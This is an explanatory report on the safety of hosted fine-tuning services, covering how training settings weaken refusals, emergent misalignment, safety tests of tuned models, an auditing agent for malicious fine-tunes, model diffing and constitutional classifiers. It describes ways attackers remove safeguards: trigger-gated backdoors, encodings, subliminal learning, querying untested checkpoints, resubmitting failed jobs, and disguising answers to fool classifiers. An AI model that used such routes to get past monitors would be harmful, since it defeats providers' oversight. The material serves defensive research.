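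The effect of fine-tuning on safety depends on the direction of the weight changes as well as their size. *AsFT* (2025) defines a direction by the difference between the weights of a model with safety training and one without it. Changes along that direction preserved safety, while changes at right angles to it quickly degraded safety. Limiting the size of updates therefore restricts harmless changes as much as dangerous ones.

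### What gentler training achieves

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the Alpaca dataset. This weakened the model's refusals even at the officially recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and batch size of 128. They then raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and cut the batch size to 64, 32 and 16. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. Extra epochs did not always do so, probably because a model trained too long on one dataset also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

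Kim and colleagues argued that much of this damage comes from poor training settings. They fine-tuned small open-weight models on Dolly and varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update. They gave the gentler runs more epochs so that a low learning rate did not simply mean less learning.

They also tested a method called an exponential moving average, which blends each new version of the weights with a running average of earlier versions:

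new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

Here η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old average to keep. The table shows the share of requests that each tuned model answered. The harder harmful requests are worded to get past refusals.

| Model and training | Plain harmful requests | Harder harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary settings | 16% | 58% | 80% |
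| Llama 2 7B, best settings | 5% | 49% | 75% |
| Llama 2 7B, averaging | 3% | 37% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary settings | 63% | 83% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, best settings | 13% | 67% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, averaging | 3% | 71% | 88% |
| Phi-3 3B, ordinary settings | 49% | 80% | 83% |
| Phi-3 3B, best settings | 18% | 66% | 78% |
| Phi-3 3B, averaging | 2% | 49% | 79% |

Better training settings cut answers to plain harmful requests by 60% to 80%. They were much less effective against the harder requests, and all three models also answered fewer harmless requests, which would make them somewhat less useful to honest customers. Averaging mostly avoided this drop in harmless answers. On Llama 2, training a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights reduced the share of plain harmful requests answered to 4%, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests answered to 73%. Many hosted services already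 train adapters, so their customers may already have some of this protection.

It isn't obvious from the formula why averaging works so well. At η = 0.25, the value Kim and colleagues found best, the last three versions of the weights make up 98% of the average, so the original model's share is close to zero. The benefit may come from smoothing out abrupt updates. At η = 0.4 the model answered no harmful requests, but its score on a general instruction-following test fell from 4.46 to 3.29 out of 10.

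There are two reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. Kim and colleagues picked the best settings by comparing the results of many combinations, which would be expensive for a provider to repeat for each customer. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that even trivial changes to a fine-tuning setup caused surprisingly large swings in safety scores. Such noise could explain some of the gap between two settings, though probably not a drop from 63% to 13%.

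The choice of data can also matter more than the training settings. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 examples from ORCA, a third instruction dataset, without special precautions, it answered only 0.19% of the harmful requests. A strict limit would slow down a customer with data like that and do little for safety.

Later work suggests that limiting epochs is a weak safeguard. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) tuned models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights for one, three and in some cases five epochs. In English tests, the extra epochs rarely changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, because for some models a single epoch had already undone most of the safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, two models that had refused every harmful request complied with more than half of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless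 examples. This happened even when the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with the safety training, although that choice cut one model's compliance from 83% to 54%.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that there are limits to how much safety a fine-tuned model can keep while gaining ability. These limits depend partly on how similar the customer's data is to the safety data. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, since some training settings can lose more safety than necessary even if none avoids the trade-off entirely.

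### Settings and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment also depends on how the provider trains. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but in only two of 12 open-weight models, which ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters. They link it to overtraining. If they are right, a customer could avoid it by using an earlier checkpoint.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried 29 schedules for changing the learning rate during training, all on one model and one subject. None gave better behaviour on other subjects while fitting the training data equally well.

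The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, may matter more. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Jason, Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney (2026) report that the choice of optimiser strongly affects emergent misalignment, while a model's size and family have little effect. Optimisers that concentrated an adapter's changes in a few directions caused more of it. None of the closed-model settings in the first table lets customers choose the optimiser, so a provider could choose one with safety in mind without reducing customers' control.

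### Constraints the provider can add itself

A provider can also change what training aims for. One common approach adds a safety term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the customer's data + λ × loss on safety examples

A larger λ gives safety more weight, but an average can hide individual failures. If a model refuses 95 kinds of harmful request slightly more firmly and stops refusing five, its average safety loss may not change. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) instead limits how often safety gets worse, and reports fewer such failures and better results on the customer's task than with weighted averages.

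Kim and colleagues tested a related method, A-GEM, which adjusts any training update that conflicts with a stored set of safety examples. When they trained Llama 2 on the Dolly dataset, A-GEM cut the share of plain harmful requests the model answered from 16% to 0.6%, but the model's general test score fell from 4.46 to 3.81. They count the need for safety examples as a drawback, though a company that trained the base model will have plenty.

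Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, studied four constraints meant for providers of hosted services. Two penalise the model for drifting from a safe reference model, one in its answers and the other in its internal activations. The third steers the model with a vector for an "evil" persona during training, and the fourth mixes in other training examples. Kaczér and colleagues judge each constraint by whether it stops the bad behaviour from spreading and whether the model can still learn harmless tasks and the narrow task in the customer's file. Learning the narrow task matters to a customer whose data looks bad for a legitimate reason, such as a firm building a detector for insecure code.

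Customers can't easily switch off these methods because the provider runs the training. The methods might still fail when customers change the settings they still control, and Li and colleagues list defences that work across different configurations as an open problem.

### What the service reports back

Services also return information while a job runs. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, customers receive statistics on the training file and, if they supply one, on a separate test file. Google Cloud shows tuning metrics as graphs, and AWS can stop a Claude 3 job when the validation loss stops improving. Customers need these figures to notice when a model has begun to memorise its examples. Li and colleagues list the fine-tuning interface as an entry point for attackers, so the information it returns can help attackers too.

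Checkpoints reveal more than loss values do, because a customer can query them. According to Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning*, the service saves roughly one checkpoint per epoch for short jobs and about ten for longer ones, and deploys each to its own endpoint while training continues. If a safety test ran only when the job ended, the customer could already have used the earlier checkpoints.

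### Can limits stop someone who is trying?

In one encouraging result, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the kind of harmless-looking data that Qi and colleagues had designed to remove refusals. With ordinary settings the model answered 46% of harmful requests, and with the best settings it answered none. A provider that fixed the settings at those values could apparently have kept that file from removing the model's refusals. But the researchers chose the settings to suit that file, and a real attacker would change the file to get around them.

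In Qi and colleagues' tests of such data on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of harmful answers rose with the number of epochs, from 7.3% after the shortest of three runs to 87.3% after the longest. On Llama 2, even the shortest run produced 54.2%. Training on their ten openly harmful examples damaged Llama 2's safety in only five weight updates. The retailer's ordinary job makes 32 updates at AWS's defaults, so a cap low enough to prevent this damage would also prevent useful fine-tuning.

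*Safety Anchor* (2026) gives a more general reason to doubt that such limits protect safety. When a defence restricts some changes to a large model's weights, an attacker can usually find other changes that produce the same behaviour, because large models have so much redundancy. The paper proposes constraining the last step of the model's computation instead.

Qi and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues, and Egler and colleagues all removed safeguards by training through OpenAI's service, so whatever limits OpenAI placed on training settings at the time did not stop them.

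No provider in the first table gives safety as the reason for its limits. OpenAI recommends leaving the settings alone at first, then adding an epoch or two if the model doesn't follow the data closely enough, or raising the learning rate if training fails to converge. Google Cloud chose its defaults for output quality. AWS mentions cost and warns that a higher learning rate can make training unstable. AWS also tunes Llama models, and for those it accepts a learning rate of up to 0.1, a thousand times its default, which suggests that the limit isn't meant to protect safety.

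A provider could still treat unusual settings as a warning sign. It could let customers change the defaults, tell them that more intensive training may weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, and test the resulting models for longer. A customer who needs ten epochs to teach a model a difficult classification task would then wait a little longer for the model.

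## Does testing the tuned model catch what data moderation misses?

A provider can also test the model after training. Testing measures behaviour directly, so it can catch damage that is hard to see in the training data, such as refusals weakened by ordinary examples. It works badly when a model misbehaves only under particular conditions, because the tester has to know which conditions to try. Researchers have had some success with an AI agent that reads the training data first and then designs its own questions. The agent still misses almost half of malicious fine-tuning jobs, and at a large provider most of its alarms would be false.

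### What OpenAI and Microsoft test

OpenAI blocks a tuned model that gives too many bad answers in any one of its 13 categories. The company's guide does not give the questions, their number or how many bad answers it allows. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, customers report error messages about crashes in a test called "refusals_v3", which runs separately for categories such as hate, sexual content and illicit acts. The name suggests that OpenAI sends the model harmful requests and counts how many it refuses.

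The test is fairly quick. Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service in 2025. According to their job log, training took about 42 minutes and testing took another 13 before the service enabled the model.

Sometimes the test itself fails to run. In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer describes three jobs in which training finished but the test hit internal errors and used up all its attempts. The provider must then either release the untested model, which could let harmful models through during an outage, or withhold it from a customer who may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI appears to withhold such models, since a reply in the earlier thread tells customers to wait a day or two before retrying a "previously rejected job".

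Microsoft checks its simulated conversation for the same four categories as the training data (violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm), and customers cannot change the thresholds for either check. None of these categories is aimed at malware, fraud or political campaigning, which are among the subjects on which Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals most. A model that had lost those refusals could still pass. Microsoft also keeps only the verdict, so anyone who later investigates the customer cannot see how narrowly the model passed.

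When a model fails, OpenAI suggests using the list of failed categories to decide what to retrain. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed run and invites the customer to review the data and resubmit the job. An abuser can use the same feedback.

### Are saved checkpoints tested too?

OpenAI's guide describes a test of the "resulting model" but does not say whether OpenAI tests the checkpoint from each of the last three epochs. OpenAI's *Checkpoints*, a reference page for programmers, describes a checkpoint as ready to use and lists its loss and accuracy, but has no field for a safety result. In Fraser and colleagues' log, the service created two earlier checkpoints and the final model in the same second, then reported one evaluation of "model", so OpenAI may have tested all three or only the last. The researchers later queried all three.

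OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says that when a customer pauses a reinforcement job, the copy of the model saved at that point goes through the normal safety screening before the customer can use it. The service also keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation scores, but the guide does not mention screening those. Microsoft's guide does not mention checkpoints.

A model's safety can change from one epoch to the next. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets and tested them after each of five epochs. Safety generally fell in the first two epochs and then recovered. By the last epoch, the two largest models were about as safe as before training. Most customers would pick the last checkpoint because it was usually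 the best at their task, but someone who wanted a less safe copy might prefer an earlier one. A three-epoch job at OpenAI leaves all three checkpoints available.

Emergent misalignment can develop in the opposite order. Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the end of each run to find the latest checkpoint that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. They report that they could not do this for GPT-4o because OpenAI returned only the final model. That conflicts with OpenAI's guide, unless they trained for a single epoch, which would leave no earlier checkpoint to return.

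Because safety can rise or fall between checkpoints, a provider cannot infer the safety of one from a test of another. It would have to test every checkpoint it lets the customer use. At about 13 minutes each, these tests would have added less than half an hour to Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuning job.

### Why the same data can pass and then fail

In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer describes tuning GPT-4.1 mini on data that paired questions about data analysis with step-by-step plans. The tuned model failed OpenAI's safety test. The customer then repeated the tuning on an older dataset that had previously produced a passing model, using the same random seed and settings, and the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence, so the fault may have been in the test. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked*,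 a customer reports that a GPT-4o model passed after supervised tuning on 1,000 examples, but that OpenAI blocked the model produced by preference tuning with the same examples as the preferred answers. The two methods train the model differently, so the second model may really have been less safe. Both reports are individual complaints about data that nobody else has examined.

Experiments on open models show that scores can vary a good deal even when nothing is broken. Fraser and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on harmless instructions, five times each with different random seeds, and sent every model 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled either 73% or 82% of them, depending only on the seed. Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model five times, more so after fine-tuning than before.

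Part of this comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature above zero, a model can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. The Llama models also gave more harmful answers on average at 0.7 than at zero. Customers usually choose the temperature, so Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every setting users can reach.

Because of this variation, a test with a pass threshold will block some models that should pass and pass some that should be blocked. Suppose a provider asks 50 questions in a category and blocks any model that gives more than five bad answers (these numbers are invented, since OpenAI and Microsoft don't give theirs). A model that gives bad answers 8% of the time is within the 10% limit, but it will fail about one test in five. A model that gives bad answers 13% of the time should fail, but it will pass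 about one test in three. If the owner can resubmit the job and the results are independent, this second model has a 73% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A provider could reduce both kinds of error by asking more questions, and could count earlier failures against a resubmitted job.

The score also depends on which program grades the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compiled 1,840 harmful questions from four public collections and graded the answers with two programs, Llama Guard 3, which checked for harmful content, and another that checked for compliance with the request. The two programs' verdicts on the same models differed, and conclusions about fine-tuning also changed with the choice of questions.

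Llama Guard was especially unreliable on models tuned to give very short answers. After training on multiple-choice questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe. If the appliance retailer tuned a model to sort customer messages into departments A to F, a grader like this might block it for answering "C" to a question about explosives. Microsoft also uses a language model as the grader in the safety evaluations it offers developers, but its fine-tuning guide does not describe how it guards against this error.

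A test that only counts refusals can record an improvement even when some of a model's harmful answers get worse. Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini answered fewer harmful requests after tuning on OpenAI's service, which suggests that OpenAI takes further precautions during or after training. But when the tuned models did comply with requests for hateful text, a few of the answers were more abusive than anything the researchers saw from the base model.

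OpenAI advises customers to run their own safety tests, but these tests may lead the company to flag their accounts. During their experiments, Fraser and colleagues received a warning that OpenAI had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten benchmark questions on that subject. They removed the questions and continued the experiments.

### Models that misbehave only under certain conditions

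Better questions and graders would fix much of this, but they would not expose a model that misbehaves only under certain conditions, such as a trigger phrase, an encoding or particular standing instructions. Asking more ordinary questions would make the provider more confident that such a model is safe.

Egler and colleagues tested their eight malicious fine-tunes of OpenAI models on a standard set of 330 harmful requests, and many of the models looked fairly safe. When they repeated the requests under the conditions set up in each model's training, the share of harmful answers rose sharply.

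The person who designed the training data knows the condition, and a tester usually doesn't. But the provider has the file, which must contain the condition, whether it is a phrase or an encoding. A tester who studies the file can therefore work out which questions to ask.

### An agent that reads the data and then asks questions

Egler and colleagues automated that kind of testing. Their auditing agent is Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, which they instructed to investigate a fine-tuning job and did not train further. It can use six tools in any order:

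- viewing examples from the training file, one at a time
- getting a summary of the whole file, which a cheaper model writes by going through it in blocks of 100 examples and picking out suspicious ones
- sending the same question to the base model and the tuned model and comparing the answers
- running the 330 standard harmful requests
- running those requests in altered form, for example with a suspected trigger added
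- writing and running short programs, mostly to encode questions and decode answers

An audit might start with a few examples from the file. If they all contain an odd phrase, the agent can put the phrase in a harmful request, send it to both models, and see whether only the tuned one complies. The agent then gives a risk score from 0 to 10, with evidence. The provider flags the job if the score reaches a threshold.

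The researchers tested the agent on 13 jobs that they ran on OpenAI's service. Eight were malicious. Two relied on special standing instructions, two used encodings, and one mixed 1% bad examples into ordinary ones. Two used insecure code to cause emergent misalignment, which in one case appeared only with a trigger. The last used subliminal learning, with number sequences from a misaligned model. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the training files for these jobs. In the file with 1% bad examples, it flagged some of the ordinary examples and none of the bad ones.

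The five harmless jobs used Alpaca's everyday instructions, HelpSteer (a collection of answers rated for helpfulness), questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code presented as teaching material. The agent audited each of the 13 jobs 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of harmless jobs per set. The table shows how often the agent flagged the malicious jobs at three false positive rates.

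| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, standard requests | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, altered requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
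| Data, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, altered requests, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The main result is a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. There were 100 harmless audits, so 1% means that only one reached the threshold score of 9. The figures in the first two columns therefore depend on how the agent scored one or two harmless audits. The last two rows are almost identical at a 5% false positive rate but far apart at 1%. Most of that gap probably comes from a few harmless audits with very high scores, not from the ability to run programs.

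More tools did not always help the agent, which did slightly worse with data and questions together than with the data alone. Egler and colleagues also measured how often the audit of a malicious job scored higher than the audit of a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent got 0.811 with the full set of tools, 0.849 with the training data alone, and 0.865 with data, questions and altered requests. Extra tools raised the scores of malicious jobs, but they also helped the agent find fault with harmless ones.

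Some of those faults were real. The model tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very coherent or useful, and training on Alpaca can also weaken refusals. Other high scores look like mistakes. For example, the agent rated the protein job as risky because it mistook the data for false medical information. An auditor that tries enough approaches can also get an ordinary model to misbehave, which Egler and colleagues count as a limitation of their method.

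With all the tools, the agent caught every kind of attack in at least some audits. The summary let it find the file with 1% bad examples, which it would otherwise have had to come across by chance. It gave some of its highest scores to the job with a trigger, perhaps because Claude had learned about such attacks from published research. It struggled more with the encoding that reads like ordinary prose than with the one that looks like noise. It did worst on subliminal learning, and when it flagged that job, it was often because the prompts were worded like a known way around refusals.

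The choice of model mattered too. With only data and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of malicious audits at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the harmless jobs suitably low scores but failed to bring out the bad behaviour in the malicious ones. All three models are old as of December 2026, and a current model would probably do better. But attackers also have better models now, and they can adapt to the agent. They could, for example, put text in the training file to distract or mislead it. The researchers' attempts to distract the agent failed, but they expect that a skilled attacker might succeed.

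Scores for the same job varied from audit to audit, so Egler and colleagues also tried pooling ten audits of each job. They gave the ten assessments to another copy of the agent, which could read the full records and investigate further. Using only data and questions, pooling detected 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. If this test also used about 100 harmless audits, an actual false positive rate of 2% or 3% could still have produced none by chance.

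### How many of the alarms would be right?

If a provider runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and 100 of them are malicious, the agent with all its tools would catch 56 of the 100 at a 1% false positive rate. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless jobs, so only about 5% of the 1,055 flagged jobs would be malicious. No provider publishes the real share of malicious jobs, but it is probably small.

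The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, and the audits covered only five jobs. The researchers chose some of those jobs to be difficult, so ordinary customers might set off fewer false alarms. The table shows how much the results depend on the false alarm rate, assuming that the detection rate stays at 56.2%.

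| False positive rate | Malicious jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56 | 4,995 | 1% |
| 1% | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 56 | 100 | 36% |

For half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.056% of harmless jobs, or one in 1,800. Researchers could not confirm a rate that low with five harmless jobs, but a provider could by using its thousands of past jobs, most of them harmless.

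At a 1% rate, no provider could reasonably block every flagged customer, so people would have to review the flags. The agent makes this easier by recording its evidence. A reviewer can repeat the question that produced a harmful answer and check that the base model refuses it. This confirms that the tuned model is unsafe, but training on ordinary data can produce the same evidence. The reviewer therefore also has to read the training file, consider what the customer said the model was for, and judge whether the damage was deliberate. The provider can then decide whether to help the customer repair the model or close the account.

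If each review took two hours, the 1,055 flags would take 2,110 hours, more than a year's work for one person, to find 56 malicious jobs. Most of the 999 honest customers would wait needlessly. Reviewers who clear about 18 harmless jobs for every malicious one may also start to clear them too quickly. They would never see the other 44 malicious jobs, which the agent had not flagged.

A provider could cut the workload by auditing only jobs that already look suspicious, such as those with odd training settings or high scores from the methods that estimate a dataset's effect. If such a screen picked out 10,000 jobs that included 80 of the 100 malicious ones, the agent would catch about 45 and wrongly flag about 99, so nearly a third of its flags would be right. The other 20 malicious jobs would never be audited. Auditing the flagged jobs a second time would help less than it seems, because the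 agent tends to make mistakes on the same jobs, such as the one about proteins, and might well repeat them.

The computing is cheap by comparison. An audit with data and questions takes about 24 steps over several minutes and costs about $1. An audit with the full set of tools costs more. Egler and colleagues paid an average of $120 per fine-tune, so a basic audit added less than 1%. For a small customer, though, the audit can cost more than the training. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 to train GPT-4o mini on 14,624 Alpaca examples for five epochs. At that rate, training on the retailer's 500 replies for three epochs would cost about 36 cents, and the audit would cost nearly three times as much.

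### Comparing the model's internals before and after tuning

All the tests so far are based on a model's answers. A provider also has the weights of both the base and tuned models, so it can look for what changed between them. Researchers call this model diffing.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple version. They ran both models on the opening words of 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and read the activations at the middle layer. For each of the first five tokens they then calculated:

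difference = average of (tuned model's activations − base model's activations)

This difference in activations carried a clear trace of the subject the model was tuned on, even on unrelated text. It should be close to zero there if fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles that subject. Two methods revealed the trace. One converts the difference into the words it most resembles, and between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data. The other adds an enlarged copy of the difference to the tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. Under this method, a model tuned on risky financial advice began to promote high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista.

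Minder and colleagues gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned, without seeing the training data. The models came from several families and had 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, some had been trained to give bad advice, which led to emergent misalignment, some played a game in which they hid a word, and one had picked up a preference for cats through subliminal learning. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent identified the training in more detail for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent did so for 1%.

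Even without asking the models anything, the agent identified the broad aim in 82% of cases. It recognised one model's love of cats, although that model's training data consisted only of numbers. Egler and colleagues' agent found this kind of attack, subliminal learning, the hardest, so comparing models' internals may help most with attacks that are hard to spot in the training file. However, the evidence for this is a single model with a harmless preference.

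The method would take a provider very little compute, because it uses only the first five tokens of 10,000 texts, or 50,000 tokens per model, and the provider would need to run the base model on them only once. The method might also work on a model that a customer has tuned more than once, if the provider compares that model with the original base model. When the researchers compared tuned chat models with much earlier versions from before any chat training, their agent could still identify the narrow training that came last.

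The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. When every training example shares one theme, the model can fit the data better by always leaning towards that theme. Removing the difference from the tuned model made its predictions worse on the fine-tuning data, but on ordinary web text it improved predictions for two of the three models tested.

This also explains when the method fails. Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the trace, and with enough of it the agents could no longer name the subject. Training for a broad professional field left a fainter trace than narrow training, and general chat training left little or none. A customer who hides a little harmful data in a large mixed file would probably leave a faint trace. The clearest traces come from customers with one narrow job, such as the retailer, whose model would presumably produce words about dishwashers and repairs.

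Those words would help a provider confirm that the retailer's model does what the retailer said it would, but they would not establish that it is safe. Medical words, for example, could come from a hospital's careful notes or from bad medical advice. Minder and colleagues measured whether an agent could describe the training, but not how often it would wrongly call a harmless model dangerous. Among the six models with emergent misalignment, the agent reliably noticed bad data or odd behaviour in three before asking any questions.

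A measure aimed at harm, such as the malicious-character feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, could be more useful here, but it works only for a kind of damage that researchers have already studied. Minder and colleagues cite a method for finding rare behaviour that nobody has anticipated. It exaggerates the difference between two models' predictions, so that something the tuned model would seldom do becomes common enough to notice.

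Egler and colleagues' agent had no tools for reading a model's internals, but they expect such tools would raise its detection rate. An agent with these tools and the training file could compare the file's subject with the words that appear in the activation difference. If the file contained number sequences but the activation difference contained words about cats, a reviewer would have good reason to look more closely.

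## Can classifiers outside the tuned model stop harmful output?

A pre-deployment test covers only the prompts the provider thought to include. Once customers are using a tuned model, the provider can run a serving-time classifier that scores each real request and answer and blocks the harmful ones.

The main argument for an outside classifier is that the customer's training cannot weaken it, because it is a separate model with its own weights. If fine-tuning leaves the appliance retailer's assistant willing to explain how to make a nerve agent, the classifier can recognise that explanation as well as before.

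In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety training and separate classifiers each reduced harmful answers from Anthropic's Claude. They used a sample of prompts that testers had written to extract information about weapons. Claude gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts without safety training and about 14% with it. Adding a classifier that checked requests cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second that checked answers cut it to 0.5%.

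Those prompts were designed to get past refusals, so the comparison understates how much safety training helps against plain requests. If tuning removes a model's refusals, only the classifier is left to stop harmful output. Suppose a base model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful answers that remain. Then 0.5% of the requests succeed. If the tuned model refuses nothing and the classifier still catches 95%, 5% succeed.

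### One request, step by step

Suppose a shopper asks the retailer's assistant whether two cleaning products are safe to use together.

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a service that first checks the request against all of the customer's chosen policies at once, to save time. If the request violates a policy, the service discards the model's output and returns a message the customer wrote in advance. Microsoft's service returns an error instead of a custom message.

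Checking the answer is harder than checking the prompt because chat assistants usually stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them. Waiting for the whole answer leaves the user with an empty screen, but showing text sooner means harmful content may appear before the check finishes. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure releases a streamed answer in segments and stops when it detects content above the severity threshold. The user gets part of an answer, and the application gets a code explaining why it ended. Anthropic's classifiers update their score after every token. OpenAI may hold back the whole answer while it runs extra checks, but only for users it suspects of breaking its policies.

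The service can also keep a log, which can reveal a pattern across many borderline questions even if none was serious enough to block. By default, OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include requests, answers and classifier results. Microsoft feeds its classifiers' results into a system that looks for repeated abuse.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can let harmful output through even when the classifier is good. During Anthropic's tests, an error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One reported attack that seemed to defeat the whole system turned out to depend on this error.

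Providers must also decide what happens when the classifier fails. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error message in the response. This keeps the customer's assistant working during an outage, but it relies on the customer's software to check for the message and withhold the answer. An abusive customer has no reason to add that check.

### Building a classifier from written rules

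Anthropic calls its classifiers "constitutional" because it trains them from a constitution, a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden. The rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but forbid help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals. Without the allowed categories, the classifier would be more likely to block a shopper's question about cleaning products.

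Sharma and colleagues had a model without refusal training write requests covering the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. To add variety, the researchers translated and paraphrased the examples, applied known jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards), and had a model invent new attacks. They also added a large pool of harmless text so that the classifiers would not block too much. They then fine-tuned one Claude model on this data to check requests and another to check answers. Detection improved with more training data, more kinds of variation and larger classifiers.

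The answer classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the full answer will turn out to be harmful. Training reduces this quantity:

total error = sum over all tokens of (error in the estimate after that token) + λ × (error in predicting the next token)

The estimate's error is measured against the label of the whole answer. The last term, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier working as a language model.

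During training, the researchers gradually replace each estimate with the highest one so far, which matches how the service uses the scores. If the scores are 0.02, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the service stops the answer at the third token, even though the fourth score is below the threshold.

### What the first version achieved

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a subject. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Counting only fully detailed answers, the most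 successful tester got answers to six questions across all their reports.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built smaller classifiers for chemical weapons alone. These raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Claude with these classifiers blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that the classifiers had not been trained on, compared with 14% for Claude without them.

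The low refusal rate was measured on the practical version, which the paid testers never tried. Their 3,000 hours of testing were on a different system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers eventually produced one universal jailbreak.

### A cheaper second version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the system's two classifiers with one that judges the answer together with the request. In further testing, testers had found ways to make Claude disguise its answers so that they looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the request.

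The new classifier needed more compute, so a smaller one checks all traffic first and passes about 10% of it to the larger one. Because the smaller classifier escalates requests instead of refusing them, its false alarms use some extra compute but don't annoy users.

In the final version, the first check is a probe on Claude's activations. The probe's score is a running average over many tokens, so one alarming word isn't enough to set it off. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the outside classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

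final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

The table compares the systems. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

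| System | Compute cost (first version = 100) | Serious flaws found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

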